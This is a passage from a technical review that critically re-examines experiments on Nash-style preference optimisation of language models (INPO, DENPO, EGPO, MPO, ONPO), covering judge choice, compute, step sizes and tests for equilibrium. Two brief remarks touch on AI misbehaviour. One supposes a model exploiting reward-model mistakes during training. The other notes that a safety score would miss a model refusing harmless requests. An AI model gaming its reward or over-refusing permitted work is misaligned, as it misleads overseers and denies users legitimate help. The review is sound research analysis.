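At the default step size, DENPO did no better than INPO. Its advantage appeared only at larger steps, where INPO deteriorated until it was worse than the starting model. Nan and colleagues conclude that DENPO's extra regularisation and exploration make large steps usable. However, INPO did best at the smallest of the four step sizes tested, so a smaller one might have done better. They also weakened the KL penalty fourfold over the same range, so the step size wasn't the only thing that changed.

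Changing the judge had a larger effect than changing the method. INPO's default models scored 7.9 points higher with GPT-4o mini as the judge than with GPT-4 Turbo, while DENPO's best setting beat INPO's by 4.6 points under one judge and 2.1 under the other. The smaller lead is about 2.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence with only three runs per method. The two judges produced mostly the same ranking, but AlpacaEval scores from different judges are not comparable.

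DENPO also used more compute, at 15.9 GPU-hours per round on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 7.2 for INPO and 12.5 for XPO. Nan and colleagues therefore continued one INPO run to six rounds, which used 45.9 GPU-hours, close to the 47.9 that DENPO used for three. DENPO then scored 57.9 on AlpacaEval and INPO scored 45.6, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. But INPO had peaked at 54.0 earlier in the run, so stopping it then would have cut DENPO's lead from about 12 points to 4. INPO may be preferable when compute is limited, since after one round it was ahead of DENPO on AlpacaEval with less than half the compute.

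INPO's performance declined over the additional rounds, although in theory more rounds should help. By the sixth round, its Arena-Hard score was 33.8, below the starting model's 36.4. Cyclic preferences can't explain the decline, because the training judge had none. The optimiser may have become unstable, or the model may have learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model that the benchmark judges didn't share. Using the training judge to compare the models from rounds three and six could help distinguish these explanations. A preference for the later model would suggest that training was still improving the model by that judge's standard, which would favour the second explanation.

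### EGPO and the apparent cycle

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one Gemma-2-2B model as the reference policy and another as the judge. They treated the judge as the true preference and used it for both training and evaluation on safety-related prompts. The results are therefore weak evidence of what people would prefer, but the setup suits a test of the algorithms because every method is evaluated on the game it was trained to play.

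They trained each method for ten epochs with β = 0.1, chose the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference, and compared those checkpoints head to head. The table gives each method's best win rate against the reference and the range of EGPO's win rates against that method.

| Method | Win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against the method |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |
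| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 53–56% |
| OMD | 72.8% | 56–58% |
| MPO | 71.9% | 51–53% |
| Online IPO | 66.8% | 65–66% |
| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version | 55.2% | 74% |

The comparison with OMD is the most informative because OMD uses the same sampling and the same kind of loss as EGPO, but without the trial step. EGPO won 56–58% of the comparisons, which is some of the best evidence that looking ahead helps with language models. However, in Zhou and colleagues' simulations the two methods performed about equally when β was large, and 0.1 was the largest value they tried. Part of EGPO's advantage may therefore come from something other than the predicted faster convergence.

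EGPO's lead over MPO is too small to show which method is better. The evaluation used 100 prompts with ten responses each, and the ten responses to a prompt are not independent. Even if they were, the standard error could be as high as 1.6 points. The training runs were not repeated, and MPO used different code and sampling settings.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the judge's preferences were non-transitive, but all the head-to-head results fit a single ranking, from best to worst: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, OMD, online IPO, the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD and the reference. MPO beat Nash-MD directly, with win rates of 51–54%, but won less often than Nash-MD against the reference. This isn't a cycle, because both methods beat the reference.

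Bradley-Terry scores can produce the same pattern. Suppose the reference always gives a response with score 0, and Nash-MD always gives one with score 1. A third policy gives a response with score 3 in 46% of cases and one with score 0 in the rest. Nash-MD then beats the reference 73% of the time and the third policy beats the reference 71% of the time, but the third policy beats Nash-MD 55% of the time. The results are therefore compatible with a judge that simply scores each response.

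### MPO with and without self-play

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on safety, starting from a fine-tuned Gemma-2B and using a preference model of the same size. They divided the prompts among three rounds. After each round, the current model became both the new opponent and the new reference. A separate cost model then scored the responses, with lower scores for safer ones, and GPT-4o compared the responses with the starting model's.

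| Model | Cost on PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost on HH-Harmless | Wins / losses / ties against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% / 21.7% / 26.5% |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% / 10.8% / 19.3% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% / 9.6% / 10.9% |
| MPO without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% / 15.7% / 54.2% |

The run without self-play used as many prompts as all three rounds together, but its costs were close to those of the first round. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can overfit to a fixed opponent, and that self-play prevents this. The effect is far larger than most differences between self-play methods. Another, simpler explanation is that once the model beats a fixed opponent nearly every time, further comparisons with that opponent contain little information, whereas comparisons with a stronger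 one still show which answers are better. A stronger opponent would then help even if all preferences came from a single score.

In another test, MPO did better when the reference moved than when it stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues see this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads to the wrong equilibrium. But a moving reference also lets the model move further from its starting point under the same β. A run with a fixed reference and a weaker penalty would help separate the two effects.

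Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, but that makes it a poor test of cyclic preferences. The cost score alone also wouldn't show whether a model became safer by refusing harmless requests. Gains in general abilities were small. After four rounds starting from Llama-3-8B, the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six difficult benchmarks, rose from 33.16 to 33.95.

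### Step sizes and rounds outside the theorems

ONPO's theorem requires a step size η ≤ 1/2 and applies to the average policy. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues used η = 100, trained for three or five rounds and kept the last policy. With the better bound on how fast win rates change, the positive term in the regret bound can then be η² = 10,000 times the negative term meant to offset it, so the cancellation behind the 1/T rate fails.

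A step size that satisfies the theorem changes the model too slowly for a five-round run, which is a practical reason to break the rule. Suppose a model gives two kinds of response equally often, and the better kind wins 70% of direct comparisons with the other. After five exact ONPO updates with η = 1/2, the model would give the better kind about 65% of the time. With η = 100, it would give the better kind almost every time after a single exact update.

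The actual updates lie somewhere in between because training stops early. One could estimate the effective step size by dividing the change in log-odds between pairs of responses over a round by the difference in their win rates, but the experiments report only the nominal η. ONPO's results on Mistral stayed above the best baseline's for values from about 67 to 200, which suggests that the nominal value matters little within that range. INPO collapsed at 1,067 in the experiments by Nan and colleagues, so the nominal value can matter a great deal above that range.

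INPO's step size is easier to reconcile with its theorem for the last policy. The experiments used η = 200 and β = 1/600, and the theorem's decreasing schedule gives steps of 400, 300 and 240 for t = 1, 2 and 3. The main problem is that three rounds are too few for a useful guarantee. Even with the smaller constants derived earlier, the theorem guarantees only that the KL distance from the regularised equilibrium is below 180,000 after three rounds, and the starting distance is already at most 1/β = 600. The faster linear rate doesn't apply, because it requires a constant step of at most about 0.007 at this β.

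EGPO's single gradient steps don't match its exact update either, both because of the problems with sampling and shared parameters described earlier and because Zhou and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient.

The benchmark results can therefore all be correct without the convergence theorems explaining them. Runs of three to five rounds are too short for the faster rate to matter, as the earlier comparison of the plain and optimistic bounds showed. The theory may still have helped researchers find good losses and sensible ways to update the opponent, and the experiments support that more modest claim.

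### What would count as evidence of equilibrium

A high win rate against one opponent doesn't show that a policy has a small duality gap. Suppose a benchmark for the running example always compares a model's response with B. A model that always answers A would score 80%, although it loses to C 80% of the time and has a duality gap of 0.6. The Nash policy would score only 50%. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have the same limitation, since each compares the model with fixed answers from one other model.

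Head-to-head results can show that a policy's gap is large, but not that it is small. If any rival beats a policy with probability p, the policy's gap is at least 2p − 1. In the EGPO experiments, this means the gap is at least 0.12 for one Nash-MD checkpoint and at least about 0.06 for one MPO checkpoint, ignoring sampling error. The results give no positive lower bound for EGPO because none of its rivals beat it. These bounds apply to the game without a penalty, but EGPO was trained for the regularised game.

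A stronger test would be to freeze the final model and train a new opponent to beat it, using the same judge as in training. The opponent's win rate would give a lower bound on the gap, and giving every opponent the same training budget would make methods easier to compare. The test could still miss stronger opponents, but it would measure the gap that the theory is about more directly than a chat benchmark does.

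The experiments also provide limited evidence of industrial use. Tencent AI Lab helped develop INPO and ONPO, but Zhang and colleagues describe research runs on public models and do not mention using either method in Tencent's products. None of the other experiments described here trained a large developer's flagship model.
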